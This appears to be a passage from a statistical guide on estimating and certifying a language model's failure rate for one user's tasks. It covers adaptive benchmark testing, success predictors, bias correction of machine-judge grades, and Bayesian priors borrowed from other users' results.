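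Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation*, calibrated five public benchmarks on the results of more than 3,000 models, using the three-parameter formula. On HellaSwag, a test of everyday common sense, their system, ATLAS, estimated ability from 41 of the 5,600 questions with an average error of 0.157, compared with 0.240 for 100 random questions. ATLAS was set to stop at a standard error of 0.1, which should correspond to an average error of about 0.08, but the actual error was twice that. One likely reason is that the standard error is calculated on the assumption that the formula is true and the calibrated difficulties are exact.

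Li and colleagues also converted each ability into a share of correct answers on the same benchmark. With 41 to 70 questions, the average error was 2.0 percentage points on HellaSwag, 2.3 on TruthfulQA and 4.8 on WinoGrande. A hundred randomly chosen questions gave similar errors of 2.4, 2.1 and 4.9 points. Errors of two to five points are small when ranking models, but they are large relative to a tolerance of 10%.

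These two systems belong to a fast-growing field. Ling, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Testing Too Much?*, reviewed 119 papers on what they call benchmark compression, 21 of them on choosing questions adaptively and 15 on when to stop. Other methods fix a small set of questions in advance, or skip whole benchmarks and predict the missing scores from the rest. Ling and colleagues conclude that no reduction is safe for every benchmark, and that random sampling can remain competitive with more complex methods. By their definition, all these methods try to reproduce the result of an already specified full evaluation. Even a perfect method would help the bookkeeper little, because a program marks the bank's questions and she has time to run them all. In the medical study, the full bank took an average of seven hours of computing time, against eight minutes for the adaptive test.

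### From ability to the bookkeeper's failure rate

To predict her failure rate, she needs the difficulty and discrimination of each question in her log. The prediction is then the average failure probability over all *N* questions:

$$\hat p(\theta) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{1}{1+e^{a_i(\theta-b_i)}}$$

Suppose that all her questions are two units below the model's estimated ability and have *a* = 1.5. The predicted failure rate is then 1/(1 + e³), or 4.7%. With a standard error of 0.30, the true ability could plausibly be 0.58 higher or lower, which gives a failure rate between about 2% and 11%. The one-sided 95% bound is 9.4%, which is below her tolerance. Under these assumptions, she could certify the model after it answered 20 bank questions, about half of them incorrectly, without grading any drafts.

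That result depends on several assumptions about her own questions, which the bank test does not check.

She has to know how difficult her questions are. The two studies could estimate difficulty because 40,000 students or 3,000 models had answered every question. If she wanted to calibrate 30 of her own questions on 100 models, somebody would have to grade 3,000 drafts. She could instead match her questions by eye to similar ones in the bank, but even an error of half a unit would raise the predicted failure rate from 4.7% to 9.5%.

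Getting the average difficulty right isn't enough either. If 80% of her questions are 2.5 units below the model's ability and the other 20% are exactly at it, the average gap is still two units. The model fails on 2.3% of the first group and 50% of the second, or 11.8% overall, because the hard questions add far more failures than the easy ones remove. Lower discrimination also raises the failure rate. If her questions have *a* = 1, close to the average in the medical bank, a gap of two units means a failure rate of 11.9%.

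The formula also assumes that one number describes the model on every kind of question. Zheng and colleagues checked this on the students' answers, where a single general factor dominated, but students and language models may find different things hard. Li and colleagues describe two models that both answered 83.3% of WinoGrande correctly. One did better on the hard questions and received an ability estimate of 1.2, while the other did better on the easy ones and received 0.6. They present this as an advantage over plain accuracy, which doesn't distinguish the two models. But the estimate could mislead a user who asks mostly easy questions, because the model with the lower estimate makes fewer mistakes on those.

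Some failures have little to do with general ability. If one in ten of the bookkeeper's questions depends on a local tax rule that the model always gets wrong, its overall failure rate is 14.3%, even if the formula is exactly right for the other questions. Zheng and colleagues warn that language models can succeed on complex questions while missing basic safety-critical knowledge. Under the two-parameter formula, the probability of such failures approaches zero as ability rises, so a test that relies on the formula can miss them.

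Adaptive tests are also poorly suited to measuring how often a model fails on easy questions. They get the most information from questions that the model fails half the time, and use the formula to estimate how it would do on easy ones. Li and colleagues removed questions that more than 95% of models answered correctly, because such questions barely help to tell models apart. But a user who wants a reliable assistant mostly gives it work it can do, and needs to know how often it fails at that work. The bank has few questions of that kind, and the adaptive test tends to skip them.

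Running the whole bank would narrow the range around 4.7%, but the prediction would still be wrong if her questions are harder or easier than she assumed.

### Predicting success on a single task

Another approach is to predict success from the text of a task. In *100 instances is all you need*, Pacchiardi, Cheke and Hernández-Orallo (2024) explain that item response theory can't do this by itself, because it can only predict success on questions that earlier models have answered and that someone has marked using the correct answers. They instead test a new model on 100 reference tasks. A predictor trained on earlier models' results then combines the new model's successes and failures on these tasks with a numerical summary of a new question's text to predict whether the model will answer it correctly. The predictor doesn't need the correct answer to the new question, so the bookkeeper could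 apply it to her whole log.

The researchers tested the method on 37,529 reasoning tasks, using GPT-4 versions as the new models and older OpenAI models for training. They also tested it on a smaller collection with models from several companies. On tasks like those in the training data, the method did nearly as well as predictors trained separately for each model on up to 21,016 graded tasks. Random reference tasks worked about as well as carefully selected ones. When the researchers held back whole types of task from training, such as arithmetic or legal questions, predictions generally became worse, and on some types even the model-specific predictors did poorly. A bookkeeper's questions would probably be a new type of task for a predictor trained on public benchmarks.

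This study's measure, the AUC, is the probability that the predictor gives a randomly chosen success a higher score than a randomly chosen failure. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. The AUC measures only the ranking. A predictor that assigns a 51% chance of success to every success and 49% to every failure has a perfect AUC, but its average prediction is always near 50%, so it is useless as an estimate of the failure rate.

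In *PredictaBoard*, Pacchiardi, Voudouris and colleagues (2025) use a measure closer to the bookkeeper's problem. It is the share of tasks a user could hand to the model, with a predictor rejecting the rest, while keeping errors among the accepted tasks below a fixed limit. They trained simple predictors for 41 models on MMLU-Pro exam questions. Most were only slightly better than guessing, and the best had an AUC near 0.7. With an error limit of 20%, the best combinations of model and predictor could accept a good share of the tasks, but the share dropped sharply at 10%, the bookkeeper's tolerance. It was lower still on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of tasks the predictors had not been trained on. The most accurate model in the study got 75% of MMLU-Pro right, so a current model would make fewer errors, though the predictors might be no better.

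The numerical summaries in both studies represent what a question is about, which may have little to do with what makes it hard. General demand scales, proposed in 2025, instead rate how much a task requires each of several broad abilities, such as reasoning or specialist knowledge. The bookkeeper could use such ratings to learn something about questions that no model has answered. Ling and colleagues list one method of this type, Scales++, which groups benchmark questions by cognitive scales and needs no earlier models' results. They note that methods with less information may be less accurate, but may also be more robust when new models behave differently. However, Scales++ estimates a benchmark score from fewer questions, and it also doesn't show how to get from that score to one user's failure rate.

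A predictor can do better if it has access to the model's answer. *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models* (Fedorova, Morosini and Podimata, 2026) starts with a model's own estimate of the probability that its answer is correct and adjusts it using graded examples. The aim is *calibration*, which means, for example, that answers given an 80% chance of being correct are correct about 80% of the time. *Multicalibration* requires this within each of a list of groups as well as overall. The paper's groups include topics and features of the model's written reasoning, such as expressions of uncertainty or self-correction.

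Their results for computer-security questions show why the groups matter. Among answers with a predicted 70% to 80% chance of being correct, the average prediction was 76.1% and the actual accuracy was 74.7%, so the predictor seemed well calibrated. But only 50.0% of these answers were correct when the reasoning included several plausible answers, compared with 90.6% of the rest. A user whose questions mostly led to reasoning with several plausible answers would have had far more failures than predicted.

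Fedorova and colleagues tested the small open model Qwen3-8B on four sets of questions. They also tested calibrating on one set and predicting on another. The table gives the results for MMLU, where the model got 83% of the questions right. The *Brier score* is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower scores are better.

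| Calibrated on | Model's accuracy on that set | Brier score on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 83% | 0.112 |
| MMLU-Pro | 75% | 0.119 |
| TriviaQA | 62% | 0.130 |
| PopQA | 21% | 0.269 |
| Nothing | – | 0.233 |

Always predicting 83%, regardless of the answers, would score 0.139. Calibrating on similar questions does better than that, but calibrating on PopQA, a set of obscure factual questions, does worse than not calibrating. The predictor had learned from a set where most answers were wrong. Groups based on reasoning carried over better than groups based on topic. The topic-based groups scored 0.432 on MMLU when calibrated on PopQA.

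Ability tests can also go out of date. Li and colleagues calibrated their system for ARC, a set of school science questions, on models released before May 2024 and tested it on later ones. The average error in ability rose from 0.084 to 0.126, and the error in predicted accuracy rose from 3.2 to 4.4 percentage points. These increases are modest, but the later models came from the months after the calibration and answered the same ARC questions, whereas the bookkeeper would be using a new model on new questions.

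### Choosing a model and finding risky drafts

The bank test is still a quick way to screen models. If she uses it to choose a model that fails on 2% of her tasks instead of one that fails on 5%, her chance of passing the 29-draft test rises from 23% to 56%. Her false-pass risk stays below 5% because she chooses the model before she sees any of the 29 drafts and tests only that one.

There is some evidence that ability estimates from multiple-choice questions carry over to written answers. Zheng and colleagues compared these estimates with scores on 141 open-ended medical questions, graded by other language models, and found a correlation of 0.83 across 34 models. That is good enough to rule out weak models, but the group included some very weak ones, which makes a high correlation easier to get. Telling two strong models apart is harder. If each estimate has a standard error of 0.30, the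 two must differ by about 0.8 units before the difference is clear, so it would be worth running the whole question bank when comparing strong models.

Predictors of whether the model will succeed on a given task can help her find risky drafts. Suppose the model fails on 6% of her questions and a predictor has an AUC of 0.7. If the predictor's scores for good and bad drafts follow normal distributions with equal spread, the riskiest fifth of the drafts contains about 44% of the failures. If she checked that fifth and corrected the mistakes, the failure rate among the remaining drafts would be 4.2%. She could also use the ranking to choose the ten questions for her separate search for failures.

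The predicted failure rate can also serve as a prior. But a certificate that relies on the prediction depends on the assumed difficulties and the formula being accurate. She could test those assumptions by grading drafts of her own, but to confirm that the failure rate is at most 10%, she would again need 29 drafts with no failures.

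## Adding grades from a machine judge

The model can quickly draft replies to all 600 logged questions, but the bookkeeper can grade only 30 of them, which leaves 570 unchecked. A second language model, called a *machine judge*, could grade the rest by her written failure rule at very little cost. The judge makes mistakes, so treating its grades as hers can give a precise but wrong answer. In *Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference* (Martinon, Merad and Raki, 2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged 568 conversations between users and AI agents. It labeled 65.5% of them unsafe, while experts labeled 52.5% unsafe. The interval from the judge's grades alone was less than half as wide as one from 100 expert grades, but it did not contain the experts' figure.

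She can use her own 30 grades to measure how far off the judge is. This works well when failures are common. A reliable model produces few failures, so her grades give her little evidence of whether the judge would notice one.

### Correcting the judge's average

*Prediction-powered inference*, or PPI, takes the judge's average over the ungraded drafts and corrects it by the judge's average error on the graded ones:

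$$\hat p_{\text{PPI}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} g_j + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(y_i - g_i)$$

Here *N* is the number of ungraded drafts and *n* the number she graded. The grade *g* is 1 if the judge flags a draft as bad, and *y* is 1 if she fails it. Suppose the judge flags 57 of the 570 ungraded drafts, or 10%. It also flags 4 of the 30 drafts she graded, and she fails 2 of those 4 and no others. The judge overstated the failure rate on her drafts by 2 in 30, or 6.7 percentage points, so the corrected estimate is 10% − 6.7% = 3.3%.

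If she drew her 30 drafts at random, the estimate is unbiased however bad the judge is. A bad judge adds noise instead, and can make the estimate worse than her own grades alone. A tuned version, PPI++, therefore gives the judge a weight *λ*:

$$\hat p_\lambda = \bar y + \lambda\,(\bar g_{\text{ungraded}} - \bar g_{\text{graded}}), \qquad \lambda^* = \frac{\operatorname{Cov}(y,g)}{(1+n/N)\operatorname{Var}(g)}$$

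Setting *λ* = 0 ignores the judge, and setting *λ* = 1 gives plain PPI. The best weight *λ*\* grows with the covariance between her grades and the judge's. She estimates it at 0.47 from her 30 drafts. The judge flagged 13.3% of her sample but only 10% of the rest, which suggests that she drew slightly more bad drafts than usual. The tuned method therefore lowers her own estimate from 6.7% to 5.1%.

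The gain depends on *ρ*, the correlation between the two sets of grades. Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026), in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, show for comparisons of translation systems that a judge saves a share of the human grades roughly equal to *ρ*², if ungraded cases are plentiful. Arawjo gives the corresponding effective sample size:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1-\rho^2\,(1-n/N_{\text{all}})}$$

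where *N*ₐₗₗ counts all the drafts, graded or not. In Arawjo's simulations, a *ρ*² of 0.4 was worth about 1.5 times as many human grades and 0.6 about 2.3 times as many. At 0.2 the gain could shrink to 6%. Arawjo therefore recommends aiming for at least 0.4 and dropping the judge below 0.2. The evalstats program requires at least 15 human grades for the correction, and Arawjo advises collecting 30. In the study by Martinon and colleagues, where the correlation was 0.59, 100 expert grades were worth 143 with PPI++, and 157 when the researchers also divided the conversations by field.

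However, about half of those conversations were unsafe, and the same judge is less useful when failures are rare. The table assumes a judge that flags 80% of bad drafts (its *detection rate*) and 5% of good ones (its *false-alarm rate*).

| True failure rate | Squared correlation | Worth of 30 grades, with the best weight |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.58 | 66 |
| 10% | 0.46 | 54 |
| 6% | 0.37 | 46 |
| 2% | 0.18 | 36 |

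So a judge can easily meet Arawjo's target on a poor model but fall below the minimum on a good model, because most of its flags there are false alarms.

### Learning the weight from 30 grades

The last column assumes that she knows the best weight. In practice she has to estimate it from the same few grades. The inventors of PPI++ wrote that its intervals always improve on those from human grades alone, which is true only as the number of grades grows without limit. Mani, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *No Free Lunch*, worked out what happens with few grades. If both sets of grades follow normal distributions, the tuned method gives a better estimate only when

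$$|\rho| > \frac{1}{\sqrt{n-2}}$$

which is 0.19 for 30 grades.

This version uses the same grades to choose the weight and compute the estimate. The usual interval treats the chosen weight as fixed, so it is always narrower than the interval from human grades alone, even when the judge is useless. In a test on protein data with a correlation of 0.81 and 20 labels, these intervals contained the true value only 87% of the time. Splitting the grades in half prevents this, because each half sets the weight for the other half's estimate. The final estimate is the average of the two. Splitting raises the required correlation to 1/√(*n*/2 − 2), or 0.28.

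Those thresholds look easy to meet, but they assume normal distributions, which pass-or-fail grades with rare failures don't follow. Mani and colleagues also derived an exact variance for any distribution. The next table applies it to the judge with the 80% and 5% rates, assuming a true failure rate of 6% and unlimited ungraded drafts. The correlation is 0.61, more than twice the threshold for splitting.

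| How she uses the judge | Worth of her 30 grades |
|---|---|
| Not at all | 30 |
| Plain PPI (*λ* = 1) | 29 |
| PPI++ with splitting | 23 |
| *λ* = 0.5, fixed before grading | 48 |

PPI++ with splitting is worse than ignoring the judge. Each half has 15 drafts, and 40% of the time none of them is a failure, so the estimated weight is zero. In other halves, a single failure can make the weight far too large. A fixed weight avoids both problems and keeps the estimate unbiased, but to choose it she would have to know beforehand roughly how good the judge is.

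A better estimate still doesn't give her a reliable upper bound. In the earlier example with two failures in 30, the usual formula for PPI++ gives a 95% bound of about 10.7%. For her own grades alone, the same kind of formula gives 14.2%, which is below the exact bound of 19.5%, so she has little reason to trust the 10.7%. Martinon and colleagues recommend at least 50 human grades for such intervals and the bootstrap when there are fewer, but the bootstrap is very unreliable on small samples with few failures.

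### High agreement with the user

Even if the judge agrees with her on most of the 30 drafts, its grades for the rest may not be reliable enough to use uncorrected. Arawjo simulated comparisons between two equally good systems, where a correct test should report a difference only 5% of the time. The simulations measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. At a kappa of 0.81, conventionally called "almost perfect", tests on the judge's pass-or-fail grades still found a false difference about 37% of the time. For rating scales, the risk was highest at agreement levels between 0.80 and 0.90. These errors can occur because a judge can rank outputs much as a person does and still consistently favour one system. Correcting the tests with PPI kept the false positive rate near 5%.

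A judge's bias can also hide a real improvement. In one of Arawjo's constructed examples, a new instruction made a model's feedback shorter and improved its quality by 1.5 points out of 25, but the judge was biased toward long answers and scored the new feedback 0.08 points lower than the old. With 15 human grades for each version, the corrected estimate was a gain of 1.43 points.

The correction works only if the bookkeeper randomly chooses which drafts to grade herself and doesn't change the judge after she starts grading. If she adjusts the judge's instructions after seeing where it disagreed with her, the judge will match her grading better on those 30 drafts than on the other 570, and the correction will understate its errors. She should use a separate set of drafts to adjust the instructions.

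### After a clean run

Suppose all 30 drafts pass. She then has a certificate for a tolerance of 10%, but she wants one for 5%, which would take 59 passing drafts. She hopes the judge's grades can make up for the missing 29.

Her grades are now all zero, so their covariance with the judge's grades is also zero. PPI++ therefore sets the weight to zero and returns a failure rate of 0% with no uncertainty, just like the textbook error bar. Plain PPI compares how often the judge flagged the graded and ungraded drafts, but she can't tell whether a difference comes from real failures or from chance variation in false alarms. Arawjo warns that evalstats treats a judge with 100% agreement as perfect. The suggested workaround is to add two invented cases, a missed failure and a false alarm, which keeps the interval from shrinking to zero width but adds no information about the judge.

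Her 30 grades tell her something about false alarms, since she knows how many good drafts the judge flagged. They tell her nothing about its detection rate, because she has no bad drafts to check. Let *d* be the detection rate, *a* the false-alarm rate and *q* the share of all drafts that the judge flags. Then

$$q = d\,p + a\,(1-p), \qquad\text{so}\qquad p = \frac{q-a}{d-a}$$

The second form is the Rogan-Gladen formula, which epidemiologists have used since 1978 to correct disease rates for errors in the test. If the judge flags 36 of the 600 drafts, including one of her 30 good ones, *q* is 6% and *a* is about 3.3%. The failure rate would be 3.5% if the judge detects 80% of failures, and 5.7% if it detects 50%. Both rates are compatible with her clean run, but only the first is within the stricter tolerance.

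A few failures help only a little. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) applied the formula to recommendations from four models and estimated one of the judge's error rates from just three human labels. Three of the four corrected rates were negative.

### Taking the judge's error rates from elsewhere

The missing detection rate can come from a separate collection of drafts that someone has already graded. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) assumes that the judge's error rates on good outputs and on bad outputs are the same in both collections. The share of bad outputs may differ, so the separate collection can contain many more failures than her own work does.

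The set of human grades still has to be fairly large. In the paper's example, the judge recognises 90% of correct answers and 70% of wrong ones, and an interval narrower than 10 percentage points takes about 200 human grades, even with unlimited machine grades. For preferences between chatbot answers, none of the seven judges tested gave a more precise result than the same human grades alone, although Claude Opus 4.6 came close. On another benchmark, the smaller GPT-4.1-mini did improve precision. By the paper's formula for large samples, at a failure rate of 6%, a judge that is equally accurate on good and bad drafts has to be right more than 95% of the time to improve on human grades alone.

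The assumption about the judge can also be false. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, used two judges to compare the models Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5 on biology questions with known answers. Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate, but one judge, Mistral Large, could hardly tell Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones. The judge's detection rate exceeded its false-alarm rate by only 9 points on Gemma's answers, compared with 38 on Qwen's. When Fiedler corrected both models' scores with one shared set of error rates, Gemma appeared 33 points worse, with an interval from 19 to 49. PPI++ with separate human grades for each model got the direction right but overstated Gemma's lead. Error rates measured on last year's model may therefore be wrong for the bookkeeper's model. Collecting more grades on the old model wouldn't help, as *Validating the Comparison, Not Just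 the Scorer* (2026) points out, because it would only make the estimate of the old error rates more precise.

*Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) addresses certification directly. Its test converts the tolerance into a limit on the share of outputs the judge may flag, then lowers that limit to allow for uncertainty about the judge's error rates. The paper demonstrates the test with 100 human grades, 10,000 machine grades and a tolerance of 25%. The test did much better when the judge's error rates were known than when they were estimated from the 100 human grades. Tests based on PPI usually did better than the version with estimated rates.

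The paper describes its limit on false passes as a finite-sample guarantee, but the theorem allows for an additional error that shrinks only with the square root of the number of failures among the human grades. At a failure rate of 6%, 30 drafts contain about two failures. If they contain only one and the judge catches it, the formula uses a detection rate of 100%. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that their approximations may be inaccurate when failures are rare. They also derive when a judge improves on human grades in large samples. With a tolerance of 10% and a true failure rate of 6%, the judge with 80% detection and 5% false alarms would weaken her test, while one with 90% detection and 2% false alarms would strengthen it.

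Another approach puts limits on the error rates instead of fixing their values. In *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026) search for the failure rate that best fits all the human and machine grades, subject to these limits. This reduced the squared error of the estimate by up to about 9%, and by up to about 30% when they also grouped outputs by the judge's confidence.

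The limits can come from outside knowledge, but in these experiments they were 75% intervals calculated from the same human grades with a uniform prior. After a clean run, the interval for the detection rate is still the prior's, 12.5% to 87.5%. Wrong limits leave an error that more data won't remove. When failures are rare, errors in the false-alarm rate matter most. According to the analysis by Shen and colleagues, at a failure rate of 6%, a small error in the false-alarm rate shifts the estimate about 16 times as much as an equal error in the detection rate.

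Methods that avoid such assumptions need many more human grades. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) describes a method that relies on random human checks. It remained valid in simulations even when all the judges failed together on 8% of the cases, but those simulations used 500 to 1,500 human labels. *Pro-Active Inference* (2026), which also combines human labels with machine predictions, reports intervals that missed the true value far too often on a data set of rare events.

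### A certificate that relies on the judge

For a simple upper bound on the failure rate, the bookkeeper would need to know the share of drafts the judge flags, *q*, and the share of bad drafts it catches, *d*. False alarms can only add to the flags, so the failure rate is at most *q*/*d*. Suppose the judge flags 12 of the 600 drafts. The 97.5% upper bound on *q* is then 3.5%. A colleague also gives the judge eleven bad drafts, and it flags all eleven, which puts *d* above 71.5% with the same confidence. Dividing 3.5% by 71.5% gives a failure rate of at most 4.9%, with 95% confidence overall.

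This would certify the stricter tolerance without using any of her 30 grades. It requires a judge with very few false alarms, since one that flags 5% of good drafts cannot give a bound below 5%. It also requires the eleven bad drafts to be as hard to catch as the model's real failures. An error the colleague invents, such as an obviously outdated tax rate, may be easier to spot than one the model makes, especially if the judge is prone to the same mistake as the model. Collecting eleven real failures from a model that fails 5% of the time would mean grading about 220 drafts, and her own grades on those would probably be enough to certify the model at 10% without a judge.

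Machine grades should count as evidence only if someone has tested the judge on enough real failures, from the same model and the same kind of task, to put a lower limit on its detection rate. The user also has to choose the judge and the calculation before seeing the results, and the certificate has to state the assumption that the detection rate also holds for the user's own cases. With 30 grades and no such test, the bookkeeper should use the judge only to choose more drafts to read.

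A machine judge can be very useful for finding failures. If it flags 80% of bad drafts and 5% of good ones, and 6% of all drafts are bad, then ten flagged drafts will contain about five bad ones on average, while ten random drafts will contain fewer than one. The user can therefore let the flags guide her separate search for failures. When she grades the 29 drafts for the certificate, she should keep the judge's verdicts hidden, because seeing a verdict first can pull her own grade towards it. The judge's mistakes may then waste some of her time, but they can't cause a false pass.

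## Borrowing results from other users

To certify the model with fewer than 29 clean drafts, the bookkeeper has so far had to assume something that her own results couldn't support. Results from the 200 other bookkeepers might support that assumption. If the model works well for nearly all of them, it probably works well for her too, and a few drafts of her own may be enough to confirm it. The usual calculation is Bayesian and uses the other users' failure rates as the prior, then updates it with her own cases.

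### From 200 failure rates to a prior

A beta distribution with parameters *a* and *b* describes how failure rates are spread over a group of users, and its mean is *a*/(*a* + *b*). Suppose that Beta(2, 38) fits the other bookkeepers' failure rates. Their average is 5%, and about 9% of them, or 18 of the 200, have a rate above 10%. If nothing sets her apart from the rest, then before she grades any drafts there is a 91% probability that her own rate is within her tolerance.

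Each bad draft then adds 1 to *a* and each good draft adds 1 to *b*. After *n* clean drafts she has Beta(2, 38 + *n*), and the probability that her failure rate exceeds the tolerance *τ* is

$$P(p>\tau) = (1-\tau)^{38+n}\,\bigl(1+(38+n)\,\tau\bigr)$$

The probability that the model's failure rate for her exceeds 10% is 8.8% before the test, 5.2% after six clean drafts and 4.8% after seven. She therefore reaches 95% confidence with seven clean drafts, instead of the 29 that the clean-run rule requires.

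The prior affects this calculation exactly as 39 earlier drafts with one failure would. The exact method requires 46 drafts when one fails, so she needs 46 − 39 = 7 of her own if none of them fail. She needs 22 if one fails and 37 if two do, instead of 46 and 61. Her budget of 30 drafts now allows for one failure.

Like any Bayesian probability, this 95% doesn't limit the risk of a false pass for a bookkeeper whose true rate is above 10%. Kopp-Schneider, Calderazzo and Wiesenfarth (2019) prove in *Power gains by using external information in clinical trials* that no way of borrowing can limit that risk and also improve a good model's chance of passing.

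### What the fit needs

Suppose the 200 bookkeepers graded 30 drafts each, 6,000 in all, and 5% of the drafts failed. The 200 observed failure rates have a standard deviation of 5.2 percentage points. Much of this is luck, because even bookkeepers with identical true rates would see different numbers of failures in 30 drafts. With *g* drafts per user, an average failure rate *m* and a variance *S*² between the observed rates, the variance of the true rates is

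$$v = \frac{g}{g-1}\left(S^2 - \frac{m(1-m)}{g}\right), \qquad a+b = \frac{m(1-m)}{v} - 1$$

Here the true rates have a mean of 5% and a standard deviation of 3.4 points, so *a* + *b* is 40 and the distribution is Beta(2, 38). If users graded different numbers of drafts, a statistician would instead choose the *a* and *b* that make the observed counts most probable.

The sum *a* + *b* is the prior's effective sample size. It determines the balance in her updated estimate, which is a weighted average of the other users' mean and her own failure share:

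$$\frac{a+k}{a+b+n} = \frac{(a+b)\,m + n\,(k/n)}{a+b+n}$$

So 6,000 drafts from other people give her as much information about the model's failure rate on her work as 40 of her own drafts would. With results from another thousand bookkeepers, she could estimate the spread of failure rates more precisely, but the equivalent number of her own drafts would barely rise above 40, because those results don't show where her own rate falls in that spread.

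Medical researchers see the same shrinkage when they use old trials to replace part of a new control group. In *Predictively Consistent Prior Effective Sample Sizes*, Neuenschwander, Weber and colleagues (2019) describe a trial that gave a drug for inflammation of the spine to 24 patients and a placebo to only six. Eight earlier trials supplied data on 513 placebo patients. The placebo response rate ranged from 12% to 37% across those trials, and because they differed so much, the 513 patients provided only as much information as 26 to 38 new ones.

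That range comes from approximating the same prior with one, two or three beta distributions. An older method of computing the effective sample size gave 26, 57 and 91 for the same three approximations. Neuenschwander and colleagues therefore propose checking that, after *N* further observations, the effective sample size has grown by exactly *N* on average. Their measure passes this check. *Applying Meta-Analytic-Predictive Priors with the R Bayesian evidence synthesis tools* (2019) also warns that the older method tends to give high figures for mixtures of distributions.

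A provider that reports only the average failure rate leaves out how much the rate varies between users, which matters just as much. The three priors in the next table all have a mean of 5% but different spreads.

| Standard deviation between users | Prior | Probability of at most 10% before any test | Clean drafts needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.8 points | Beta(1, 19) | 86% | 10 |
| 3.4 points | Beta(2, 38) | 91% | 7 |
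| 2.4 points | Beta(4, 76) | 96% | 0 |

With the smallest spread, the bookkeeper would get her certificate without grading anything. The same happens if someone pools all 6,000 drafts, which gives roughly Beta(300, 5700) and treats other people's drafts as her own.

The fit also assumes that the other users are comparable to her. They must use the same configuration and a similar failure rule, and must have drawn their test questions at random from their own work. The 200 should include people for whom the model worked badly. If dissatisfied customers cancelled and their results disappeared from the data, the prior is too favourable.

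She should use everything she already knows about herself to choose her comparison group. If one of her clients works in the trade with unusual tax rules, she is no longer a random member of the 200. She should compare herself with the bookkeepers who have such clients, but there may be only ten, too few to estimate a spread well.

### Three ways to borrow less

Statisticians have developed several methods for cases where the other data may not fit. The simplest is the *power prior*, which raises the likelihood of the other users' data, *L*(*p*; *D*₀), to a power *δ* between 0 and 1:

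$$\pi(p \mid D_0, \delta) \propto L(p; D_0)^{\delta}\, \pi_0(p)$$

*π*₀ is the prior she would have used without the other users' data. If it is Beta(*a*₀, *b*₀) and the others had *k*₀ failures in *n*₀ drafts, the new prior is Beta(*a*₀ + *δk*₀, *b*₀ + *δ*(*n*₀ − *k*₀)). Setting *δ* = 0 ignores the others' data, and setting *δ* = 1 counts each of their drafts as one of hers. If the others had 300 failures in 6,000 drafts, setting *δ* = 1/150 gives their data the weight of 2 failures in 40 drafts.

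Although this looks like the earlier prior, a uniform *π*₀ turns it into Beta(3, 39), so she needs 20 clean drafts instead of seven. The uniform prior adds one imaginary failure and one imaginary success, and the extra failure matters a great deal because the other users contribute only two. If she doubles *δ* to 1/75, she needs eight clean drafts, and if she halves it to 1/300, she needs 25. The formula doesn't determine the right *δ*. Kopp-Schneider and colleagues also describe an adaptive version, which uses the *δ* that best reconciles the two sets of data.

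A *hierarchical model* estimates the amount of borrowing from the differences between users. In its common form, each user's failure rate is converted to log-odds, and these follow a normal distribution:

$$\log\frac{p_j}{1-p_j} \sim N(\mu, \tau_u^2)$$

If the spread *τ*ᵤ is zero, all users have the same failure rate and their data can be pooled. If it is very large, each user's failure rate has to be estimated from that user's data alone. The analyst gives *μ* and *τ*ᵤ priors, so the result allows for uncertainty about the spread. With 200 bookkeepers, allowing for this uncertainty makes little difference, and the fitted beta distribution is a good shortcut. With ten, it matters a lot, because ten are too few to rule out a large spread and the prior for *τ*ᵤ influences the answer.

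A hierarchical model's estimate for one group can depend heavily on data from the others. Neuenschwander and colleagues reanalysed a cancer trial with 179 patients in ten disease subtypes. One subtype had two patients, neither of whom responded to treatment, yet the model's estimate for it carried as much information as data from 54 patients. When the researchers allowed a 50% chance that each subtype was unrelated to the others, the equivalent number of patients fell to 18.

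The third method, the *robust mixture prior*, makes that doubt explicit. The bookkeeper gives a weight *w* to the prior from other users and the rest to a vague prior that ignores them:

$$\pi(p) = w\,\text{Beta}(2, 38) + (1-w)\,\text{Beta}(1, 1)$$

In *Information borrowing in Bayesian clinical trials*, Weru, Kopp-Schneider and colleagues (2025) interpret *w* as the probability that the outside data are relevant at all. They say that trials have used this method more than other borrowing methods, perhaps because convenient software exists for it.

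Her own results change the weight. The updated odds are the original odds multiplied by how much better the first part of the prior predicted her results than the second. *On the interplay between prior weight and variance of the robustification component* (2025) gives the formula for two beta distributions. After a clean run of *n* drafts it reduces to

$$\frac{\tilde w}{1-\tilde w} = \frac{w}{1-w}\cdot\frac{38\cdot 39}{(38+n)(39+n)}\cdot(n+1)$$

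Suppose she puts 20% on the uniform prior:

| Clean drafts | Weight on other users' results | Probability of at most 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 75% |
| 1 | 88% | 83% |
| 3 | 93% | 89% |
| 7 | 96% | 94% |
| 10 | 97% | 95.3% |

Her 20% doubt raises the number of clean drafts she needs only from seven to ten (after nine, the probability is 94.8%). The doubt shrinks quickly because a clean run of ten has a probability of 63% under the prior from other users but only 9% under the uniform prior.

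But the uniform prior is an odd way to express her doubt. Half of it lies on failure rates above 50%, and a single good draft already counts heavily against those. She is more worried about a failure rate of perhaps 15%. If she replaces the uniform part with Beta(3, 17), which has a mean of 15%, ten clean drafts raise the weight on other users only from 80% to 90%, and she needs 15 for a certificate. Weru and colleagues studied normally distributed measurements, where the vague part of the prior can be as wide as the analyst likes. If it is too wide, it predicts every result badly, and the weight moves to the outside data even when they conflict with the new data. The study also found that the centre of the vague part can strongly affect the errors. The uniform distribution is a standard choice for pass-or-fail data, but this example suggests that it can shift too much weight to other users'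 data when failures are rare.

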